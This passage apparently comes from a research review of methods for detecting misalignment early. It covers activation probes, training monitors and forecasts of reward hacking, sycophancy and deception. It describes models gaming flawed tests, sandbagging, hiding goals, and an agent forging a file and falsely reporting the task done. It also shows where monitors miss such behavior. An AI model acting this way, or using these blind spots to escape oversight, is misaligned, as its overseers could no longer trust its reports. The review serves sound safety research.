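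The monitor probably failed on models that were already misaligned because it measures how much a model has changed since the start of training, and a model that begins misaligned and stays that way may change very little. Recalibrating the monitor didn't restore its accuracy. A developer therefore needs a separate reason to trust the model from which a training run begins.

**Missing examples.** The last row of the table comes from a test on bad advice, with no bad-advice or extreme-sports data in the calibration set. Llama's calibration set had only three dangerous checkpoints and Qwen's and Gemma's had none, and their monitors missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. Mistral's had 65, from insecure code and other data, and its monitor missed 1.9%. So the regressor needs some dangerous examples, though they can cover a different subject from the test. A developer who has never produced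 a misaligned version of a model can't calibrate this monitor for it.

### A search for internal turning points

*An Emergent Mirage* found no internal change that reliably coincided with the start of misalignment. Its researchers trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In 2025, Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's weights suddenly change direction as misalignment begins. To look for such turns, the new study compared the weights v at step t with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

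turn(t) = cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t))

The score is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the weights double back.

The score spiked near step 200 in the first phase, but the spike didn't match the change in misaligned answers, and it didn't recur when the researchers trained on risky advice again. The score rose and fell in every phase, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch pushes on the weights, also didn't show when misalignment began.

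These results are evidence against using turns in adapter weights as an alarm, but the researchers did not measure activations. The score also misses steady movement, because a model whose weights moved towards misalignment in a straight line would score −1 throughout, with no spike. The drift that Nghiem and colleagues measured in activations was mostly along one line, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

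Nghiem and colleagues also tried a monitor based on the overall size of the adapter's weight changes. It missed 50.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16.7% of the safe ones. Giving the regressor the size of the change in each layer reduced these rates to 17.1% and 10.8%, which was still much worse than using the seven trait directions. The weights alone may be less informative because an adapter's effect on activations depends on the rest of the model.

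### Trait directions that form in early pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found their very early trait directions in OLMo-3 7B, an open model. They extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Before 0.22% of pretraining was complete, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed even earlier. In Apertus 8B, another open model, the directions were present at the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

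These directions are evidence that the model could represent the traits, but not that it had adopted them. A model in pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a harmful character named Alex and had the model continue a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet. In one comparison, the unsteered model hardly showed the trait, scoring an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and steering along the direction added about 13 points.

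Early directions could still be useful for monitoring, since those that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted during pretraining also steered the finished assistant. A developer could extract a direction before assistant training and track the model's activations along it. However, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, so a readout along one of them would register less than a third of any movement along the final direction. A developer could extract the direction again at each checkpoint, but the score would then change partly because the direction had changed.

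### Better questions can also give a lead

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) showed that intervening inside a model could reveal an ability before ordinary prompts did. The researchers trained a small image generator on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested whether it could draw small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When they changed the model's internal representation of the prompt, for example by adding the part that stood for "blue", all the runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

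But a stronger prompt produced the small blue circles just as early, at about 6,000 steps. The researchers wrote colors as amounts of red, green and blue, so they could exaggerate a bluish (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The 2,000-step lead therefore came from better elicitation, which didn't require access to the model's internals. In a test with photographs of faces, an internal intervention produced women in hats from about 500,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed to do so after 2 million.

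Drawing a blue circle is an ability, and a model may have an ability without tending to use it. A more recent experiment comes closer to forecasting a trait. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write programs, rewarding answers that scored well on automatic tests. The tests were flawed, and a program could trick them. During training, the pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% as reward hacking, or tricking the flawed tests, spread to about 65% of the answers.

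At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a program and asked whether it solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how a program could pass without solving the task. Two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The scores rose before hacking became common. Checkpoints with high scores and little hacking tended to come before heavy hacking, so forecasts that used the scores were better than those that used only the current hacking rate.

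This score gives warning earlier in training, but it comes from what the model writes, so it is a behavioral evaluation with well-chosen questions. Beigi and colleagues also tracked activations just before each reply, along directions they had built from the scored replies at one checkpoint. Removing these directions while the model ran reduced hacking, which suggests that they play a causal role. But showing that the activations add to the warning would require a forecast based on them that is earlier or more accurate than one based on the written replies.

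The questions also measure knowledge that an honest programmer would want. As the researchers acknowledge, recognizing a weakness in a test can help someone fix it. However, the scores stayed high when the researchers switched to a reward that suppressed hacking, and hacking quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward. The questions therefore detected a remaining risk that the hacking rate no longer showed.

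### Predicting reward hacking before training begins

It is even possible to forecast reward hacking before a run starts, without reading any activations. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulator that learns from smaller runs how hacking spreads. For every training prompt, it tracks the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack the test or do something else. It then repeats two steps:

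1. Sample answers for the next batch of prompts, using the current probabilities.
2. Update the probabilities of all the prompts to imitate the effect of rewarding those answers.

In simplified form, the update for one prompt is

new probabilities ∝ α × (current probabilities) + β

where α strengthens or weakens each behavior and β adds what the model picks up from other prompts. Suppose that a prompt's current probabilities are 50% correct, 10% hacking and 40% other. If α doubles hacking, leaves the rest alone and β is zero, the proportions become 50 to 20 to 40. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they are about 45%, 18% and 36%. Repeated updates of this kind can turn a rare hack into the usual answer. (The actual simulator applies the update to log-odds.)

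Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten training runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict what would happen to Qwen3-4B under eight training plans, which varied in the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. For each plan, the simulator needed only sample answers taken from Qwen3-4B before training. Its average error was 11.3% in predicting the median step at which half the answers would be hacks, and its ranking of the plans had a 0.85 correlation with the actual ranking. Estimates from five actual runs of each plan did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because runs of the same plan vary widely.

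The researchers also used the forecasts to choose among prompt orders they had designed to delay hacking, picking the four that looked best in simulation. In real training, hacking became dominant an average of 96.6% later under these orders than under four standard ones. The hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of this timing, since a model that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach the halfway point.

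Forecasting when half the answers will be hacks is much less demanding than detecting the first signs of a trait, because an ordinary evaluation would detect hacking well before it reached that level. The simulator also needs a detector that recognizes the hack, and smaller runs that used the same prompts and have already produced the hack. Deng and colleagues tested it on two known loopholes in programming tasks, so it is unclear whether it would work for sycophancy or deception, which are harder to label automatically.

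## Probes for hidden sycophancy and deception

Sycophancy and deception are hard to label because the text of an answer often doesn't reveal them. A model that agrees with a user may be flattering them, or the user may be right. A false denial of a hidden goal can read exactly like a true one. A probe could help if the activations differ where the text doesn't. But a model that hides a trait this way is already acting on it, so detecting the trait then shows that a probe can find what a reader could miss, but not that it can do so before the behavior begins. Most research on probes for these two traits is about hidden behavior, and very little is about timing.

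### Where probes find sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied one form of sycophancy. A model answers a question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. Gemma 3 4B did this on 21% of the questions in a standard test and kept its correct answer on 31%. The researchers trained logistic probes to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic outcomes, using activations from the residual stream, the MLPs and the individual attention heads. (An attention layer contains several heads that work separately.)

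The residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and the MLP probe reached 97.3% near layer 10. Probes were accurate on only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, but steering those heads worked best, raising Gemma's accuracy after the user's challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%. Steering along the residual-stream probe's direction raised it to 46.9%, hardly more than the 45.1% from adding a random direction to the MLP outputs. A probe can therefore be almost perfectly accurate where its direction has little influence on the trait.

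The published examples include the model's second answer, and the sycophantic one opens with an apology. A probe that reads activations from that point on can easily detect the change, because the text already shows it. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes with a classifier that used only the text. In two Qwen models, the probes were as accurate as the classifier in weak cases of sycophancy and 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate in strong ones. Results vary between models, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable linear direction for capitulation in either model it tested.

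### Agreement, praise and opinions

A single sycophancy score may also miss some forms of the trait. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished three behaviors in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. In sycophantic agreement, the model agrees with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5, although it answers 6 when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, the user claims 6 and the model agrees. In sycophantic praise, the model tells the user "You are brilliant", whatever answer follows.

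The researchers extracted directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise at every layer of Qwen3-30B. The two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both of them throughout. Adding one direction to the activations changed the matching behavior and had much less effect on the other two, and this held in two more models.

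Training could therefore turn a model into a flatterer with little effect on a readout for sycophantic agreement. However, the agreement direction may partly represent falsehood instead of deference, because sycophantic agreement in these tests always endorses a false claim and genuine agreement always endorses a true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in to users on facts with giving in on opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 0.61 and 0.92. The steering directions for the two forms had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A single probe trained on both forms in Llama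 had an AUROC of 0.92 on each. So a developer can cover the forms of sycophancy it has collected examples of, but can't assume that a probe for one form will detect another.

### Activations that resemble one mode and answers that resemble another

A model's activations can resemble one mode of sycophancy while its answers resemble another, as Jain, Yost and Abdullah found in *Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026). They presented Gemma 2 9B with 948 situations involving social pressure. In each one, the model answered under a neutral instruction and under three personas, which agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The researchers then checked which persona the neutral condition resembled most:

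| Nearest persona | By activations at layer 18 | By the text of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids conflict | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Seeks approval | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Agrees out of warmth | 8.6% | 25.0% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant internally but expresses this in a sociable style, and that evaluations of its output capture only part of its sycophancy.

The comparison behind the 84.7% figure always picks one of three sycophantic personas, even if none is close, so the figure doesn't mean that the model was conflict-avoidant 84.7% of the time. If, on some scale, the neutral activations were at 0, the conflict-avoidant ones at 5, the warm ones at 6 and the approval-seeking ones at 9, the nearest persona would be conflict-avoidant in every case, even though the neutral activations were well away from all three. Something like this seems to have happened here,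 because a clustering method put the neutral condition in its own group, with no overlap.

The text comparison is also weak at detecting conflict avoidance. A judge model asked to identify the condition behind each answer recognized 72.0% of approval-seeking answers but only 18.7% of conflict-avoidant ones, no better than guessing among five options. If even the conflict-avoidant persona's answers don't look conflict-avoidant, neutral answers probably won't either, whatever the activations are like. Part of the mismatch may therefore arise because conflict avoidance is hard to see in text.

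Probes distinguished the conditions perfectly from layer 14 onward, but each persona had its own instruction in the prompt, which a probe could detect directly. When only the situations supplied the pressure, accuracy at layer 18 was still 96.7%. But the wording of those situations differed between modes, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have relied on those differences.

The experiment used one finished model, so it couldn't show whether activations or answers change first during training. The modes were already separable at layer 14, while the model's next-word predictions diverged only after about layer 23, but this sequence occurs while computing a single token. Evidence of early detection would require a training run in which neutral activations moved towards one of these modes before the answers did. The experiment does suggest that two measures of "sycophancy" can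 disagree about which form a model has, and that a developer who reduces the form visible in the text may leave the other unchanged.

### What a probe learns from labels based on behavior

Genadi and colleagues used a judge model to check whether each answer was correct, and Baez and colleagues used one to label whole conversations. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared answers with the known truth. High accuracy in these studies means that a probe agrees with labels for behavior that has already occurred, so it can't show that the probe would have detected the trait before the behavior changed.

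Detecting a trait before it affects behavior would lower a probe's measured accuracy. Suppose that halfway through a training run, a model's activations have begun shifting towards sycophancy but the model still corrects its users. A judge labels these answers "not sycophantic". The probe learns to give them low scores if they are in its training data, and a high score counts as a false positive if they are in the test data. The most accurate probe is therefore one whose score changes exactly when the behavior does. Nghiem and colleagues' training monitor had the same problem because they fitted it to the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint.

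A test of early detection would use only conversations in which the model held firm. Researchers would score these with the probe at every checkpoint and see whether high scores predicted that the model would give in later. They would also need to compare the probe with the probability the model assigns to the sycophantic answer, which might rise just as early.

### Early successes with deception

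In an early test of deception probes, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) used "sleeper agents", models with a planted trait that appears only when a trigger is in the prompt. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.99. The method needed almost no data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the probe is the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

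In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression worked best, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%.

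That last figure was too high. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work for *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%, so its miss rate was about 27% instead of 4% or less. The false positive rate also depends on the harmless text used to measure it. *Position* tested these probes on honest text with surface features of deception, and the probes often flagged harmless sarcasm or recitation.

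### A high AUROC with few cases caught

AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a monitor needs a threshold that produces few false alarms. Suppose 2 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every deceptive case and the other 98 score lower. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows only one false alarm catches none of the deceptive cases.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme example. Its benchmark puts AI agents under pressure during everyday tasks involving email, shopping or payments. An auditing model then compares each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one case, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file with the original filename, sent that instead and reported that it had sent the label.

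A probe for explicit false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. The test had only 37 deceptive runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the 56.8% figure is about 41% to 71%. A detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold.

These false positive rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of harmless runs. The AUROC shows that the rate among the harmless runs in this test was much lower. AUROC equals 1 minus the share of harmless runs that outscore a deceptive run, averaged over the deceptive runs. Every harmless run above the threshold outscores the 43.2% of deceptive runs that the probe missed. If F is the share of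 harmless runs above the threshold, then

0.432 × F ≤ 1 − 0.979

so F is at most about 4.9%. This could still be a lot of false alarms when deception is rare. If 2% of 1,000 runs were deceptive, the probe would catch about 11 of the 20 and could raise up to 48 false alarms.

The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden deception. Gemini models produced the runs, but Zhang and colleagues took the activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the finished transcripts. The probe had no access to the deceiving model's internals, so it could only detect deception recognizable from the text.

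### From one kind of lie to another

Probes often fail on lies that differ from their training examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested a logistic probe on four kinds of lies told by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. At the deeper of two layers, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 when the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, and 0.56 when it concealed that it knew the user's gender. The AUROC was 0.31 for deliberately wrong answers in harmful contexts and 0.13 for false denials of hazardous knowledge. Probes trained on examples from each test set scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at the same layer, so the layer's activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies.

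An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually scores a lie as more honest than the truth, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing the score would give 0.87, but a developer facing a new kind of lie wouldn't know to reverse it. More complex probes did no better on average.

This may be partly because researchers often produce training examples by instructing models to be honest or dishonest. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted responses that were neither true nor false. Probes could still distinguish the instructions, so a high AUROC on such data may show only that a probe detects the instruction.

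*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the facts used as training statements explained 2.5% and the layer explained 2.7%. The study therefore proposes a separate probe for each kind of deception. The best general-purpose probe raised the average AUROC over ten test sets from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best probe for each set raised it to 0.797. On one test of lying under pressure, a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

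The larger gain comes partly from hindsight, because the researchers picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. With dozens of candidates, some will score well by luck. The researchers' experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching probes in advance can also work, as long as the developer knows what kind of deception to expect.

### Role-play and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the character. In the easier test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the character's prompt. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's prompt. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

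| How researchers built the probe | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no (2024) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (2025) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (2025) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" as a follow-up question (2026) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

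The obedience test helps explain the failures. A model is told to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the test compares "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction, with "(13)", which is true but breaks it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they usually rated the obedient false answer as more truthful. They had learned to detect compliance, which goes together with honesty in most training data. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on this test but 0 on another, in which a character privately held a false belief.

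Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on examples in which the model had to answer incorrectly, which separated truth from obedience. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because the probe's training data contained no characters of this kind. Other confusions probably remain to be found. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 on the harder role-play test.

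These tests count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant says by default. A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request isn't deceiving anyone in the usual sense, and a developer might prefer a monitor that doesn't flag it. But a probe whose output tracks a character's beliefs could also fail to flag a model that drifted into a harmful character on its own.

### Lies learned in training

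Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether probes that detect prompted lies also detect lies a model has learned. They trained 13 models to conceal information and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence of that information. One model treats the user as female when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where guessing scores 0.5. Between prompted lies and trained ones, balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the 2025 probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that used the question "did you lie?" It fell from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier that used only output probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so some of the failure came from thresholds that no longer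 suited the models. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage.

More training data improved the results considerably. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Evidence suggested that this last model may not have known about its habit when it denied having it. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the habit.

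However, output probabilities worked about as well as activations. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this test and 0.908 for the probe. A tester who can see output probabilities might therefore not need a probe.

The eighth model had the goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but it behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%. It caught only 2% of the same denials to free users, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's persona for free users in some sense "believes" the denial. A monitor that ran only on free users' prompts would miss the goal, as would a behavioral evaluation on those prompts.

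### Models that sincerely hold harmful values

Haralambiev makes a general argument about this kind of failure. A deceptive model, or "liar", represents both what it is really doing and what it claims to be doing, and deception probes detect the trace this conflict leaves in its activations. A "fanatic", which regards its harmful behavior as good, has nothing to conceal, so there is no such conflict for the probes to detect. Haralambiev supports the argument with a theorem and a small experiment.

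**The theorem.** It concerns a model that misbehaves on a hidden set of inputs. A function F with a secret key k determines the set:

T = {x : g(x, F(k, x)) = 1}

Here x is an input, g is a simple yes-or-no rule, and F is a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient method can tell its outputs from random ones without the key. By the theorem, no efficient method can then predict whether an input belongs to T noticeably better than by guessing. A successful predictor would also distinguish F from random, which contradicts the assumption that F is pseudorandom.

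The theorem applies to a model with a pseudorandom trigger regardless of the model's beliefs or values, so it covers a liar as well as a fanatic. It doesn't apply to either if the trigger is simple. Haralambiev argues that training models to justify their behavior pushes their triggers towards the complexity the theorem requires, but presents this as a hypothesis.

The theorem also does not by itself rule out probes. Haralambiev reasons that a probe can do no better than a detector that sees only the inputs, because a model can compute its activations efficiently from those inputs. But the model does so using the key stored in its weights. To act on the trigger, it must compute whether the input belongs to T, and the result must pass through its activations before it affects the answer. A probe can look for that result, which a detector that sees only inputs cannot do. The theorem would rule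 out probes only if the model also scrambled this computation so that no efficient probe could read the result.

Haralambiev compared two versions of Mistral 7B that both respond with hostility to questions about losing weight. One is simply hostile, while the other first gives a reason that presents the hostility as protecting the user. Haralambiev applied a probe modeled on the sleeper-agent work at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In the middle layers where the contrast was clearest, the probe flagged the simply hostile version 96% of the time and the version with a justification 21% of the time.

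However, the probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers, 83% in earlier layers and 48% in later ones. With so many false positives, it is a poor test of what probes can do. A second probe read the activations just before the final answer and flagged the version with a justification 0% of the time. On a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, that version scored 10.05. An alarm that also triggered on unusually high scores might have caught it. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one, the probe flagged it every time.

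Haralambiev reproduced the main results on Gemma 3 4B, so they aren't limited to one model. But both versions were openly hostile, and a few questions about dieting would have revealed the problem. The experiment shows that one kind of probe can miss harmful behavior that comes with a justification, but not that the model sincerely held harmful values or that no internal readout could have detected them.

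### Measuring values instead of conflict

An internal readout can target a trait directly instead of looking for conflict. A trait direction for malice, or the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found, is meant to respond to the trait whether or not the model is hiding it. Cooney and colleagues also recommend auditing models directly for undesired goals. They point out that even an honest model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

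Haralambiev's own data offer some support for this approach. A technique called the logit lens converts activations into scores for words. At the final layer, the average score for words related to hate was −0.37 in the simply hostile version and +0.71 in the version with a justification. The activations therefore differed even though the deception probe missed the second version. But only one version writes a justification before its answer, and this difference in format may explain some of the gap. The comparison at that layer also leaves out the harmless model, so it doesn't show that the score could separate harmful values from harmless ones.

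Targeted probes are limited here, as with lies, because the developer has to guess which harmful value to look for. A malice direction built from villains' lines might not detect a harmful model whose reasoning is about protecting people. The developer would need examples of a model presenting harm as kindness, and examples of real kindness on the same subjects so that the probe doesn't simply detect talk of protection.

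## Signals that come before the text within one response

A monitor can also read a model's activations while the model is writing and raise an alarm before the harmful part of an answer appears. This gives only seconds of warning, but that may be enough to stop the answer or send it to a stricter check.

A probe that flags a harmful answer before the model writes it may only have learned to recognize risky requests. Some requests are much more likely than others to lead to harmful answers, and their wording often shows which, so such a probe's scores would correlate with harmful answers even if it couldn't predict what this particular model is about to do. To show that a probe predicts the model's behavior, researchers have to compare it with a classifier that reads only the user's prompt.

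### How much the prompt gives away

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 readouts of harmful requests in 15 models with text classifiers trained on the same prompts, and tested both on reworded requests. With activations read at the end of the user's instruction, a classifier based on word counts ranked harmful requests better than Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, in every model. Other probes did about as well as a classifier using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text produced by a separate small model. An earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), found that probes for malicious prompts had learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and that methods based on short word sequences performed comparably.

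A readout taken slightly later, just before the first word of the reply, caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false positive rate. Part of that gap came from refusals that the researchers' keyword search had missed. The readout also closely followed each model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues count this as a weakness because they want a monitor that still works when the model wrongly complies, but it is an advantage for forecasting what a model will do.

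They also devised a test that separates recognizing a request from predicting the act. It uses only requests that one of two models, A and B, refused and the other answered:

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

π(A) is the chance that A's readout is higher for a request A refused than for one A answered, and π(B) is defined the same way for B. If both readouts measure only how alarming a request looks, they rank the requests identically. Since A refused exactly the requests that B answered, a π(A) of 0.7 then means a π(B) of 0.3, and Π is zero. A classifier that sees only the prompt therefore always scores zero, and readouts score above zero when they follow their own model's decisions. Using the probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal as the readout gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

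### Reward hacking, word by word

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B on examples of reward hacking. They also trained control models on ordinary instructions, and others on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Their monitor works in three steps:

1. At every token, an SAE converts the activations of each of the last four layers into features.
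2. A logistic classifier for each layer uses a compressed version of these features to estimate the probability that they came from the hacking model and not the control.
3. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and layers, and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

The researchers trained the monitor only on the control and the 100% hacking model, then compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks (P) with the share of hacks that the monitor flags (R):

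F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

| Hacking examples in training | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.760 | 0.897 | 0.907 |
| 10% | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| 50% | 0.946 | 0.868 | 0.903 |
| 90% | 0.941 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| 100% | 0.961 | 0.784 | 0.903 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model hacked. If 90 of 100 answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.947. The scores also don't measure early detection, because they come from answers without written reasoning, which the monitor classifies only after averaging over the whole answer.

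Wilhelm and colleagues examined timing separately by having the models write out their reasoning before answering. In Llama, the estimated probability of hacking was high at the start of the reasoning and then fell. In Qwen, it rose sharply towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when 5% or 10% of the training examples were hacks, and was more even throughout the reasoning when the share was higher. These patterns held for reasoning from 64 to 512 tokens long, so monitoring only the first few words would work better for Llama than for Qwen. The researchers conclude that the signal often appears inside the model before it appears in the output, but they did not record when a hack first became visible in the text, so the curves don't measure how much earlier the signal appears.

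The classifier's labels also record which model wrote each answer, not whether the answer was a hack. Both models received identical prompts, so a prompt-only classifier could not have told them apart. But Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in activations even on unrelated text, and a classifier could use these traces to recognize the hacking model even during an honest answer. Predicting which of one model's answers will be hacks is a different task. Some prompts may offer more opportunity to hack than others, so the prompt alone might help predict hacks, but the study has no prompt-only baseline for this task.

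*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by comparing honest and cheating attempts by one model at the same programming problem. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and gave it up to three turns to revise its code. A judge labeled an attempt as cheating if the final files contained a shortcut, such as a deleted test, even if the shortcut failed. An activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.987 at the end of the last turn and 0.949 three quarters of the way through it. A quarter of the way through, on problems where the model could not edit the tests, the monitor reached 0.716.

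The problem is the same in each comparison, so its wording can't help the monitor. But earlier turns differ between attempts and may already contain a shortcut, so a full prompt-only baseline would have to read the earlier code and error messages. For unfinished turns, Jiang and colleagues compared their monitor with another activation probe, which doesn't show whether a text classifier could have done as well with the same partial code. On finished files, a classifier using 22 simple features of the code and tests reached 0.985. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown detection before the act, since the model may already have written the shortcut three quarters of the way through a turn.

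### Unsafe answers predicted from the reasoning

A monitor has more time when a model reasons at length before answering. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied five open reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had each model answer from that point, and used a judge to label the answer safe or unsafe. They trained a logistic probe to predict that label from the last layer's activations at the end of that sentence.

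For a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of harmful requests, the probe's F1 for identifying safe answers was 69 out of 100. GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 from reading the reasoning text, a fine-tuned text classifier scored 44, and random guessing scored 27. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases. The text can mislead a reader because a model may write that a request is illegal and then fulfill it. The probe's advantage was less consistent in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On a measure that covers all classification thresholds, the best text classifier matched the probe in one model (53 for both) and beat it in the other (61 compared with 54).

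The probe's F1 before any reasoning, about 50, is the nearest thing to a prompt-only baseline. It rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end, so much of the predictive information was available once the model had read the request. All the requests were harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing harm, but it may have recognized the kinds of request these models tend to refuse. A text classifier trained on the prompts alone would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

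Chan and colleagues estimate that reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning. They also found that probes trained to predict the answer a model would give if it stopped immediately were better at forecasting later answers than probes trained to forecast those answers directly. This suggests that the model's eventual answer is often settled early. If so, a developer could interrupt the reasoning, have the model answer and judge the result without access to activations. Chan and colleagues had already generated such early answers to obtain their labels, so they could have tested whether the probe forecasts better than this method.

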